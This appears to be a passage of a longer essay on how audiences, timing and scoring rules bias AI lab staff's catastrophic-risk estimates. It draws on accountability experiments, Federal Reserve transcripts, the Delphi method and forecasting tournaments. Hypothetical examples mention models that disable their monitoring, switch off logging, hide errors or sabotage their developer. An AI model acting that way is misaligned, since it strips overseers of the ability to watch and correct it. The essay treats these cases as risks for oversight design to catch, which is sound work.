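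Later research complicates the earlier findings. Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 accountability experiments from before 2017, whose participants included students, auditors and negotiators. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) reviewed 57 studies, published since 1998, of accountability in organisations and found mixed results. One study linked accountability to higher job satisfaction and another to more tension at work. Hall and colleagues also stress that accountability is a state of mind. If a lab promises that managers won't see individual answers but staff assume they will, staff will answer as if managers were reading.

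Most people at work answer to more than one audience. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) simulated a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies, some of whom managed client accounts while others did research or creative work. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In a lab meeting of product managers, researchers and safety staff, each person may likewise speak for the benefit of their own department, so the discussion may be less balanced than the lab expects.

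### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides a test outside the laboratory. Its 19 members are experts with reputations to protect, and they judge an uncertain future together. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones.

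Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publishing transcripts of its policy committee's meetings would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could check this by comparing what committee members said before and after they learned that outsiders would read it.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that publication made members more reluctant to disagree with the chairman. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before publication, members of the Board of Governors in Washington disagreed with the chairman's proposal 29% of the time. Afterward, their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, and that of the regional bank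 presidents fell by about four.

Most of this disagreement does not show up in formal votes. Over the whole period, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of votes did. If a lab's review panel records only its final decision, readers may likewise mistake real disagreement for near-unanimity.

Publication also made members prepare more. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to sort the words of 149 meetings under Greenspan into topics. After 1993 the meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members used more numbers. The economy was changing too, so the researchers compared new members with experienced colleagues at the same meetings. New members have less of a reputation, so they have more reason to care what outsiders think of them.

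The new members reacted differently in the two main parts of a meeting. In the discussion of the economy, they used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Greenspan said little in the first discussion but opened the second with his own view. This largely fits the experiments, as members prepared harder before they had heard the chairman and conformed afterwards. But Greenspan's opening statement may not be the whole explanation, because members could prepare for the first discussion in the weeks before the meeting, whereas they had to react on the spot in the second.

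It is harder to say whether publication improved the committee's judgment. Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how much others later took up the topics that member had raised. New members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. However, influential members can still be wrong. Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members recommended the correct policy. They found that publication helped overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased, but that it did harm when the economy was booming. This result relies on a mathematical model of what members knew and wanted, so it is less certain than the fall in dissent.

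Even if publication was good for the Fed, a lab shouldn't assume it would be good for risk estimates. Iaryczower and colleagues count errors in booms and recessions equally, and the Fed's committee can correct a wrong interest rate at its next meeting, usually about six weeks later. A lab that misses a true warning of catastrophe may not get another chance. It can therefore tolerate some biased dissent in order to hear the warning.

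The transcripts may also have moved some of the debate out of the meetings. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* that committee members who want to look competent will settle their disagreements informally and then appear united on the record. They found the Fed's data broadly consistent with this, though there are no transcripts of the informal talks. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Lab staff could do the same privately before a review.

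Members changed how they spoke even though the public couldn't read their words for five years. A lab that promises to publish individual estimates only after several years shouldn't expect staff to answer as freely as they would in private.

The regional bank presidents had local audiences too, and after 1993 their recommendations depended more on local conditions. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that if unemployment in a typical president's region went from about three percentage points below the national rate to about three points above it, the president's recommended interest rate would go from 0.14 percentage points above the committee's decision to 0.14 below it. They found no clear relationship before 1993. The presidents may have been trying to appeal to readers in their own regions, which would match the behaviour of Brown's advertising staff.

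### Audiences at a lab

Applying these findings to AI companies takes some guesswork, because the experiments mostly used strangers who had no power over each other, and the Fed's members had secure terms of office. The directions of effect given below are inferred from this research.

| Audience | What staff may think it wants to hear | Likely drift in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | That the launch can go ahead | Down |
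| Safety team | That its work is needed | Up |
| Board | That management has the risks under control | Down |
| Regulator | That the company follows its own policy | Down, with more cautious wording |
| Investors | That the company will grow without legal surprises | Down in conversation, up in formal disclosures |
| Public | Different things from different groups | Towards the group whose respect the person wants |

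The line manager is probably the worst person to read individual answers, because respondents know which answer the manager prefers and the manager influences their pay and promotion. If a safety team runs the survey and reads the names instead, respondents may exaggerate the risk, particularly those who would like to join the team.

Sending the answers to both managers and safety researchers won't make the errors cancel. Suppose that 16 people all believe a risk is 10%. Engineers, thinking of their manager, report 5%, and safety researchers, thinking of their own colleagues, report 20%. If 12 of the 16 are engineers, the average is 8.75%. If four are, it is 16.25%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of respondents, since their beliefs are the same in both cases.

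Boards and regulators can look at the evidence with more detachment, but detachment also has drawbacks. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar choice for intelligence agencies. Analysts who depend completely on politicians may tell them what they want to hear, while those who answer only to one another may ignore what policymakers need and write, like academics, "only for each other". A safety team whose only readers are other safety researchers could likewise ignore what decision-makers need.

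Tetlock and Mellers also describe how analysts defend overestimating a threat by saying that underestimating it would have been a much worse mistake. A safety researcher who believes a risk is 5% might report 20% to a board for this reason. The board is likely to also weigh the severity of the harm, so severity would be counted twice. It would be better for the researcher to report 5% and argue separately that 5% is too high to accept.

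Investors are an unusual audience because a company has an incentive to play down risks to protect its share price, but also a legal incentive to disclose them. An employee may help the company by playing down a risk at a sales meeting, while a lawyer who omits the same risk from a prospectus may expose the company to lawsuits. Statements made in either setting are therefore not a good guide to what staff believe.

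### Private fears at Anthropic

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If he is right, the people whose judgment counts most in a company's official rating express less concern in public than in private.

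Two colleagues replied in public. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, said Coxon was right about what staff believed. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. Nolan noted that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

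These replies support Coxon's claim that people at the company are worried. They give much less support to his claim that the same people tell the press something milder, since Hubinger and Marks had just said publicly, under their own names, how worried they were. They may be unusual, because people who would rather keep quiet don't post replies. But Coxon is only one witness to the difference between private and public statements. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and nobody else can check the conversations he described. Axios reported that dozens of people inside AI companies had sounded increasingly "spooked" over several months. This is further evidence of worry, but these people were talking to journalists, so it gives little support to the claim that they tell the press something milder.

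Even in private, someone talking to a frightened colleague may express more fear than they feel, just as people in the experiment sounded more liberal when they expected to meet a liberal. Fear is also a poor guide to probability. A person can reasonably tell a colleague they are frightened by a 1% chance of human extinction and describe the same risk calmly to a reporter the next day, without misleading either one.

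The September statements also don't contradict Anthropic's official rating, which covers only present models. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Showing that the rating was insincere would require evidence that the people behind it privately thought the risk from present models was higher than "low", and none of the three said this.

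Financial interests make the statements harder to interpret. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though it can't show that he was right. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he would lose money if a warning hurt the whole industry but might gain if it mainly hurt Anthropic.

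The coming share sale could lead employees who stayed to either overstate or understate the risk. Critics who see the warnings as marketing also say the warnings invite regulation that would protect the biggest AI companies from smaller rivals. If so, shareholders gain by sounding alarmed. But talk of extinction could also frighten investors or lead governments to restrict the technology, which would give shareholders a reason to keep quiet. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't correct an employee's estimate by moving it up or down.

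### Choosing readers whose views staff can't guess

A company that wants careful answers can try choosing a reader like the stranger in the 1989 experiment. The procedure below is untested at AI labs, but each step follows from the evidence above.

1. List everyone who will see individual answers and everyone who will see only the totals, and show staff the list. Nobody who influences a respondent's pay or promotion should see that person's answer.
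2. Recruit about 12 outside readers who understand the subject and have no financial stake in the company or its competitors. Half should have argued in public that the risks are high, and half that they are low.
3. Tell staff, before they start thinking about the question, that two of these readers may ask them to explain their reasoning. Choose the two by lot once the answers are in.
4. Ask executives and team leaders not to give their own opinion on the question until then.
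5. Ask each respondent afterwards what they thought the readers hoped to hear. If most of them name the same answer, the audience's views weren't really unknown.

The lottery in the third step makes it hard for staff to please their readers by slanting their estimates. With six worried readers and six sceptical ones, the chance that both readers are worried is 6/12 × 5/11, or about 23%. Someone who exaggerates the risk to please worried readers will therefore face at least one sceptic 77% of the time, and someone who plays it down will face at least one worried reader just as often. If ten of the 12 readers were worried, the chance of facing a sceptic would be only 32%, so exaggerating would probably please both readers.

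The readers don't have to question everyone. In the 1989 experiment, people wrote down their thoughts before any conversation took place, so expecting one was enough to change those thoughts. A company with 60 respondents could pick 15 at random for 20-minute interviews, which would take five hours in total. It has to hold these interviews, though, because staff will soon notice if nobody is ever interviewed.

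The fourth step resembles a method that the political scientist Alexander George called "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases in a structured debate. According to Psych Safety's summary, George thought it crucial that nobody knew what the top leaders wanted. Greenspan could have come closer to this by speaking last in the discussion of interest rates.

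AI companies will find this step the hardest because their leaders have already stated their views publicly. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, said that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to Axios. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down. Anthropic publishes its view of its current models in its risk reports. Employees can already tell that the approved answer is "high" for future superintelligence and "low" for the model their company is about to release.

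Staff whose estimates drifted towards their leaders' views would therefore rate future risk as high and present risk as low. Hubinger's statements fit this pattern, but that alone is no reason to doubt him, since an honest person could believe both.

Executives can't take back what they said in interviews, but a company can ask narrower questions that those interviews didn't cover. Staff know what the chief executive thinks about superintelligence, but they are less likely to know what odds the chief executive would give that outside testers will get a particular model to disable its monitoring within the next three months. The company would still have to combine many such answers into a judgment about catastrophe.

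Staff will also get to know the readers. After a few rounds, they will have compared notes about which readers ask hard questions and which answers are well received. Replacing a third of the pool each round would slow this down, and the answers to the fifth step would show when that was no longer enough.

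## Choosing when to ask

A company can tell staff before they start using a new model that they will have to explain their risk estimates, or it can tell them after they have formed an opinion of the model. It can ask for the estimates before or after staff discuss the model, and before or after executives choose a release date. Research mostly favours the earlier time in all three cases. But an early estimate can affect how a person interprets later evidence, so a company needs to ask more than once.

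### Before staff see the evidence

In Tetlock's 1983 murder-trial study of first impressions, people who didn't expect to justify their judgment gave extra weight to the evidence they saw first. *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability removed this bias and also helped people remember the evidence. In the 1983 study, accountability helped only people who knew about it before they saw the evidence.

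A later experiment used predictions the researchers could check. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. One group believed its predictions were anonymous. A second learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The group that knew beforehand predicted more accurately than the other two, and its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

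The likely reason is that people who expect questions read more carefully. Someone who learns about the questions later can still find better arguments for their impression, but can't easily recover details they never noticed. At a lab, staff who know from the first day that they may have to explain an estimate can keep notes on what the model does well and badly, as the four people who tested Claude Opus 4 did. Staff who first hear about a survey after using a model for three weeks have to rely on memory, which may mainly hold the first thing that impressed them.

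Warning people early that they will have to justify a judgment can also make them use too much of the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger randomly assigned 160 students to conditions in which they predicted either a student's grades or how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Some of those predicting grades learned only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he played tennis a few times a month and that his friends thought him honest. These irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, and the effect was larger among people who expected to justify their predictions.

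A lab reviewer could make the same mistake with a long file of test results. If a model has disabled its monitoring in two tests, forty pages showing that it translates accurately shouldn't make the reviewer less worried about sabotage, but they might. The company can help by stating which risk each test is about. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people also responded more strongly to relevant extra information, so a better file should help them more than it helps people who don't expect to be questioned.

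### After staff have committed themselves

In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had already rated the policies and expected to defend their views mostly looked for reasons why they were right. People who didn't expect to defend their views thought in about equally complex ways whether they rated the policies first or last. Giving an answer therefore did little harm on its own, but giving one they would soon have to defend made people less self-critical.

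O'Brien argues in *Recipe for Bias* (2009) that once prosecutors file charges, they have publicly taken the view that the defendant is guilty, and if the case goes to trial they succeed by persuading a court. Similarly, a lab team that writes its safety argument after executives have approved a model has to persuade reviewers that the decision was right, which may make the team slower to see evidence against it.

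People may even put more resources into a decision because it has gone badly, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13.1 million on average, compared with about $9.4 million from those who had inherited the choice.

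Job insecurity can make it worse. O'Brien describes a study by Fox and Staw (1979), in which administrators were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they had to justify themselves to a sceptical board. A safety manager who approved a model for internal use may likewise find it hard to report a month later that the model is more dangerous than they thought, especially if they could lose their job over the approval.

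*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce escalation. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of on its outcome. The last now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in a public record of replications, lists a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) to reproduce the accountability results. They followed the original procedure as closely as possible and found no effect, then ran a second study with stronger accountability instructions.

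Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested two remedies in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker, but no support for reducing the risk attached to failure. Labs should therefore be cautious about relying on a promise that nobody will suffer for admitting a mistake, though they should still make the promise because people deserve it.

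Setting a limit in advance is the easiest remedy for a lab to adopt. Before anyone uses the model, the lab could commit in writing to investigate further if the median estimate of a risk exceeds 5%. Anthropic had such a rule for its surveys about Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but not for Opus 4.6. A lab can also give the release decision to people who didn't approve the model for internal use. It will lose some expertise by doing so, so a panel with half its members from the earlier decision and half new seems a reasonable compromise.

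### Private estimates and discussion

A group discussion can spread useful information, but it can also make people agree for bad reasons. Suppose eight reviewers privately put a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, an average of 5.75%. Their team leader opens the meeting by saying 1%, and everyone moves halfway towards that figure. The average falls to about 3.4% and the highest estimate to 10.5%. If the company has only the figures from the meeting, it can't tell that the group started out more worried. It also can't tell whether the most worried reviewer learned something or just gave way.

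The company can collect a sealed estimate from each reviewer before the meeting. An estimate is sealed if a custodian outside the reviewers' chain of management keeps it and shows nobody the individual figures until everyone has replied. The reviewers can then talk freely, and the company still has a record of what each of them reported before hearing the others.

The Delphi method goes further by replacing some or all of the meeting with written rounds. Each person gives an estimate and reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, without names, and people answer again. After a few rounds, the organiser usually stops and takes the median or average of the final answers. In the example above, the reviewer who estimated 20% might explain that the model twice switched off a logging tool during her work. Her colleagues could then weigh that fact without knowing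 whether it came from a senior researcher or a new hire.

*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, describes an early use of the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest. Their estimates have never been tested against a real outcome, so the experiment shows that people converge under Delphi but not that they become more accurate.

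Other studies used questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five cases, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence that Delphi gives more accurate estimates than a normal meeting, although many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. A lab that uses the method should keep the first estimates as well as the last ones, because the final median could hide a danger that only one researcher knew about.

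Even a sealed estimate may affect how the person who made it interprets later evidence. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes a study in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and another 122 a mock criminal case. All of them first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors, that asked them not to reach hasty opinions, but they still tended to interpret new evidence in favour of whichever side they were leaning towards. This is a drawback of asking early, but people form leanings whether or not anyone asks. Writing them down at least lets a company see how far they moved when the evidence changed.

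It can also help to ask again in private after the discussion. In his 2017 interview with Julie Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back once the audience leaves. Suppose a researcher reports 8% before a meeting, says 3% during it, and reports 8% again the next morning. The meeting probably changed only what the researcher was willing to say. If the last answer is 3%, it is more likely that colleagues persuaded them, though they may want to appear consistent.

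### Testing against a release date

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known example of a safety assessment under time pressure. The Washington Post reported in July that the company had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. According to one employee, it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. Someone from the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them but acknowledged that time had been tight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

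In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People also complained that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones.

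Both of OpenAI's replies may be right. A computer can run tests in an hour that once took a team weeks, and a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2023. But automated tests check for dangers somebody has already thought of. They don't give people more time to notice new ones, or to change their minds about a model after their first few days with it.

Time pressure can affect judgment as well as coverage. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. Under time pressure, people relied more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and the number they started from. An AI researcher with three days to judge a model may likewise rely on the previous model's rating and adjust it too little, which would make the estimate less accurate but not dishonest.

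A public launch date gives people another reason to be dishonest about risk. A researcher who raises their risk estimate from 2% to 10% before the company sets a date is contributing to a decision, but one who does so afterwards is asking colleagues to cancel a launch. The executives who chose the date are also committed to it and may look for reasons to keep it. Estimates sealed before the announcement would show whether staff became less worried because of new evidence or only after the date was fixed.

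### Assessing each release, or the whole company at intervals

Assessing risk on a fixed schedule can reduce this pressure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. METR piloted this approach with four companies, examining their most capable internal models and how the companies used and monitored them.

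The argument is strong for risks that begin inside the company. A model that might sabotage its developer can do so as soon as staff give it access to important systems, perhaps months before customers can use it. Some internal models may never be released publicly. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which is easy to treat as a side issue when assessing a single model. If staff answer the same questions every few months, a change in their answers is easier to interpret than a difference between two surveys written for different launches.

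The main drawback is delay. METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. It had to write a private report for each company, agree on which confidential information it could publish, and give the companies a week's notice of the public version. METR expected the risk it was studying to grow substantially "in the coming months", so its findings had probably lost some of their value before outsiders could read them. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

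Suppose an assessor publishes a report every 26 weeks, with the same delay of nine weeks. The findings are nine weeks old on publication day and 35 weeks old just before the next report. On average, readers are relying on findings that are 22 weeks old. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, it will roughly quadruple over 35 weeks. Publishing every 13 weeks would lower the maximum age to 22 weeks, but even constant publication couldn't lower it below nine weeks unless writing and approval were faster.

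Assessing each release avoids most of this delay, and the company can still decide against releasing the model. A periodic report may not be tied to a decision, so executives can note its warnings and carry on. It can come under commercial pressure too, for instance if it is due just before a share sale. The best arrangement is probably therefore a full assessment at regular intervals, plus a short one before each major release covering what has changed. Anthropic's combination of risk reports and system cards already resembles this. A company should also repeat the full assessment early if a model is much more capable than its predecessors or gets access to more sensitive systems.

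### A timetable for one model

The timetable below is for a hypothetical model that takes 12 weeks to go from its first internal users to public release. Nobody has tested the whole sequence at a lab. About 30 people take part, and the custodian gives each a code that links their answers over time.

| Week | What the company does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives the 30 people access, shows them the questions, and says that outside readers may ask them to explain their final estimates. Sets the limits that will trigger an investigation. | Start using the model and keep notes |
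| 2 | Prepares to decide on wider internal use | Give a first sealed estimate before the decision |
| 6 | Circulates the main test results | Give a second sealed estimate before discussing the results |
| 7 | Circulates all the estimates and reasons without names | Revise their estimates in private |
| 8 | Holds a meeting at which leaders speak last | Give a final estimate in private the next day |
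| 9 | Decides whether to release the model, and only then sets a date | Nothing |
| 11 | Compares the final version with the one that staff tested | Answer again if anything important has changed |
| 12 | Releases the model | Report anything that would change their estimate |
| 24 | Carries out its next periodic assessment | Answer the same questions again |

Staff give their first sealed estimate in week 2 because wider internal use is already a risky decision. If asked on the first day, they would mostly give opinions about the previous model. They should know that they won't have to defend this first figure to anyone. The outside readers see only the week 8 estimate and the reasons for it, so staff can change their minds before then without embarrassment.

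In week 11 the company should ask again if the model has had further training, if it has new tools or access to more systems, or if there has been a serious incident. A small correction to how the model formats its answers wouldn't be a reason to ask again. If the company isn't sure whether a change matters, it can ask five of the 30 people to try the new version for a day, and ask everyone else only if one of the five raises their estimate.

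A simple rule is to ask for a written reason when a person's estimate rises or falls at least threefold, or when it crosses a limit the company set in week 0. Ratios work better than percentage points here because a move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point, but it means the person now thinks the risk is ten times as high. The reason can be as short as "the model hid an error from me twice this week" or "I had misread the question". The person should say what changed their mind and whether it was new evidence, a colleague's argument or a correction.

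The rule has to apply equally to increases and decreases, unlike Anthropic's follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey, which questioned only the worrying answers. It also shouldn't make changing an estimate more trouble than keeping it, so the custodian could ask a fifth of the people whose estimates barely moved for a sentence of explanation too. If a major test has gone badly and someone still says 1%, the company needs to know why just as much as if they had gone up to 10%.

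All this takes each person perhaps two hours over the 12 weeks, apart from the meeting and the time spent using the model. A company with only one week before a launch could still collect sealed estimates on Monday, circulate them on Wednesday, meet on Thursday and ask again on Friday. It would then know what its staff believed after five days with the model, but might miss the kind of danger that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

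## Scoring forecasts and running internal tournaments

If a company records its staff's estimates and when they were made, it can later compare them with what happened and reward the most accurate forecasters. Such rewards encourage honesty about events that are fairly common and easy to check, but they do little to encourage it about catastrophes, because a forecaster who understates a very small probability can expect to lose almost nothing.

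### Judging the reasoning or the result

A company can judge people on how they reached an estimate (process accountability) or on whether the estimate proved accurate (outcome accountability). Suppose a researcher studies every test result carefully and puts the chance of an incident at 5%, and then the incident happens. She would get a good review for her process and a bad one for the outcome, although a single result can't show that 5% was wrong.

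Tetlock and Mellers describe how process and outcome accountability can each fail. Process accountability can become a ritual of trying to look rigorous to superiors. Outcome accountability punishes bad luck and gives people a reason to manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, both at a cost to the company.

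Most researchers used to favour process accountability, but their experiments usually lasted a single session, so participants had no time to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month experiment that was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people made forecasts on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Everyone first took a 90-minute course in forecasting.

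The researchers then randomly assigned people to three systems. The outcome group knew that only accuracy would count. The process group got a score out of 100. Half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of the members' written reasons. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

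The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. The Brier score measures error. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.5 in the version used here. The last column shows how often people who read a forecaster's reasons changed their own forecast.

| System | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
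| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. The hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. Chang and colleagues had expected the outcome group to do better in the long run, because people who answer only for results can experiment and drop whatever doesn't work. They had also thought that the process group might do better at first and that the hybrid group would fall in between, but the individual results showed neither. Feedback may also have contributed to the difference, since the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned what had happened but didn't see its Brier scores until the end. Among people working alone, the process group also had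 a higher dropout rate (22%, compared with 14% in the outcome group).

A separate comparison suggests that any accountability is better than none. Forecasters who received no feedback and answered to nobody scored 0.411, while a similar group under outcome accountability scored 0.282 (lower is better). This evidence is weaker because the two groups were not well matched and only one group had any training, though training made no measurable difference elsewhere in the study.

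The last column of the table may matter to a lab as much as the scores, because a board that hears "10%" also needs to know what to fix. The process and hybrid groups wrote more persuasive reasons. When readers did change their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the reasons came from. A hybrid system therefore seems best for questions that events will settle. For questions about catastrophe, a company has no results to judge and can only assess the process.

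### Two ways to score a probability

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. If someone reports a probability *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.0625. Chang and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

A linear score equals the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that this score is still in common use even though it isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A researcher who believes a risk is 1% and reports 1% can expect a score of 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9802. If she reports zero, she can expect 0.99. A company that used this rule would therefore reward staff for reporting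 small risks as zero.

The Brier score is proper. If *p* is what the person believes, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The person can't change the first term on the right. The second term is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is ln(*q*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. The expected cost of misreporting is

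*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens scores minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this rule to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, as a lab should.

### Turning 1% into 0.1%

Suppose a researcher believes that a risk is 1% but reports 0.1%. Misreporting worsens her expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. It worsens her expected logarithmic score by 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014. The table compares this with two other misreports.

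| Belief | Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |

If the true risk is 1%, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% less than a hundredth as much as it penalizes calling a 60% chance 50%. It also penalizes forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% equally, because both are 0.9 percentage points from the true risk. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecast about five times as heavily as the 1.9% forecast. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that this may make the logarithmic score the better choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk.

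Even the logarithmic loss is small compared with what the researcher could gain by shading her forecast. If the company pays $1,000 for each point of score, she expects to lose eight cents by shading under the Brier rule and $14 under the logarithmic one. If she owns $20 million of the company's shares and thinks a candid answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lowering their value by 1%, she expects candour to cost her $200.

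The company could pay more, since multiplying a proper score by any positive number leaves it proper. But to outweigh $200, it would have to pay over $14,000 a point. If the event then happened, a researcher who had honestly said 1% would lose about $65,000, which few employees would agree to risk.

Small pressures also do the most damage to small probabilities. Suppose staff feel that they gain *b* for each unit they take off an estimate, and the company charges them *k* for each point of Brier score. They will choose the report that makes *b*(*p* − *q*) − *k*(*p* − *q*)² as large as possible, which gives

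*p* − *q* = *b*/(2*k*)

People take the same number of percentage points off every estimate, whatever the value of *p*. Pressure just strong enough to lower a 50% estimate to 49% would also lower a 1% estimate to 0%.

A forecaster who believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.1% has a worse expected score, but will usually score better on a single question, because 0.1% beats 1% whenever the event doesn't happen. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and in that case the forecaster who always said 0.1% will beat an honest colleague. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to penalize a low forecast. In a tournament on extinction, a forecaster therefore earns the most by reporting zero.

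### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests roughly a 30% chance, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy in the hope of a profit. Companies have used such markets to find out what staff know but may not want to tell their managers. The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of three companies. Cowgill had helped set up Google's market.

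| Company | Period | Questions | Traders | Trades per person | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2005–2007 | 270 | 1,465 | 48 | $10,000 in prizes each quarter |
| Ford | 2010 | 149 | 902 | 10 | A few $100 gift certificates |
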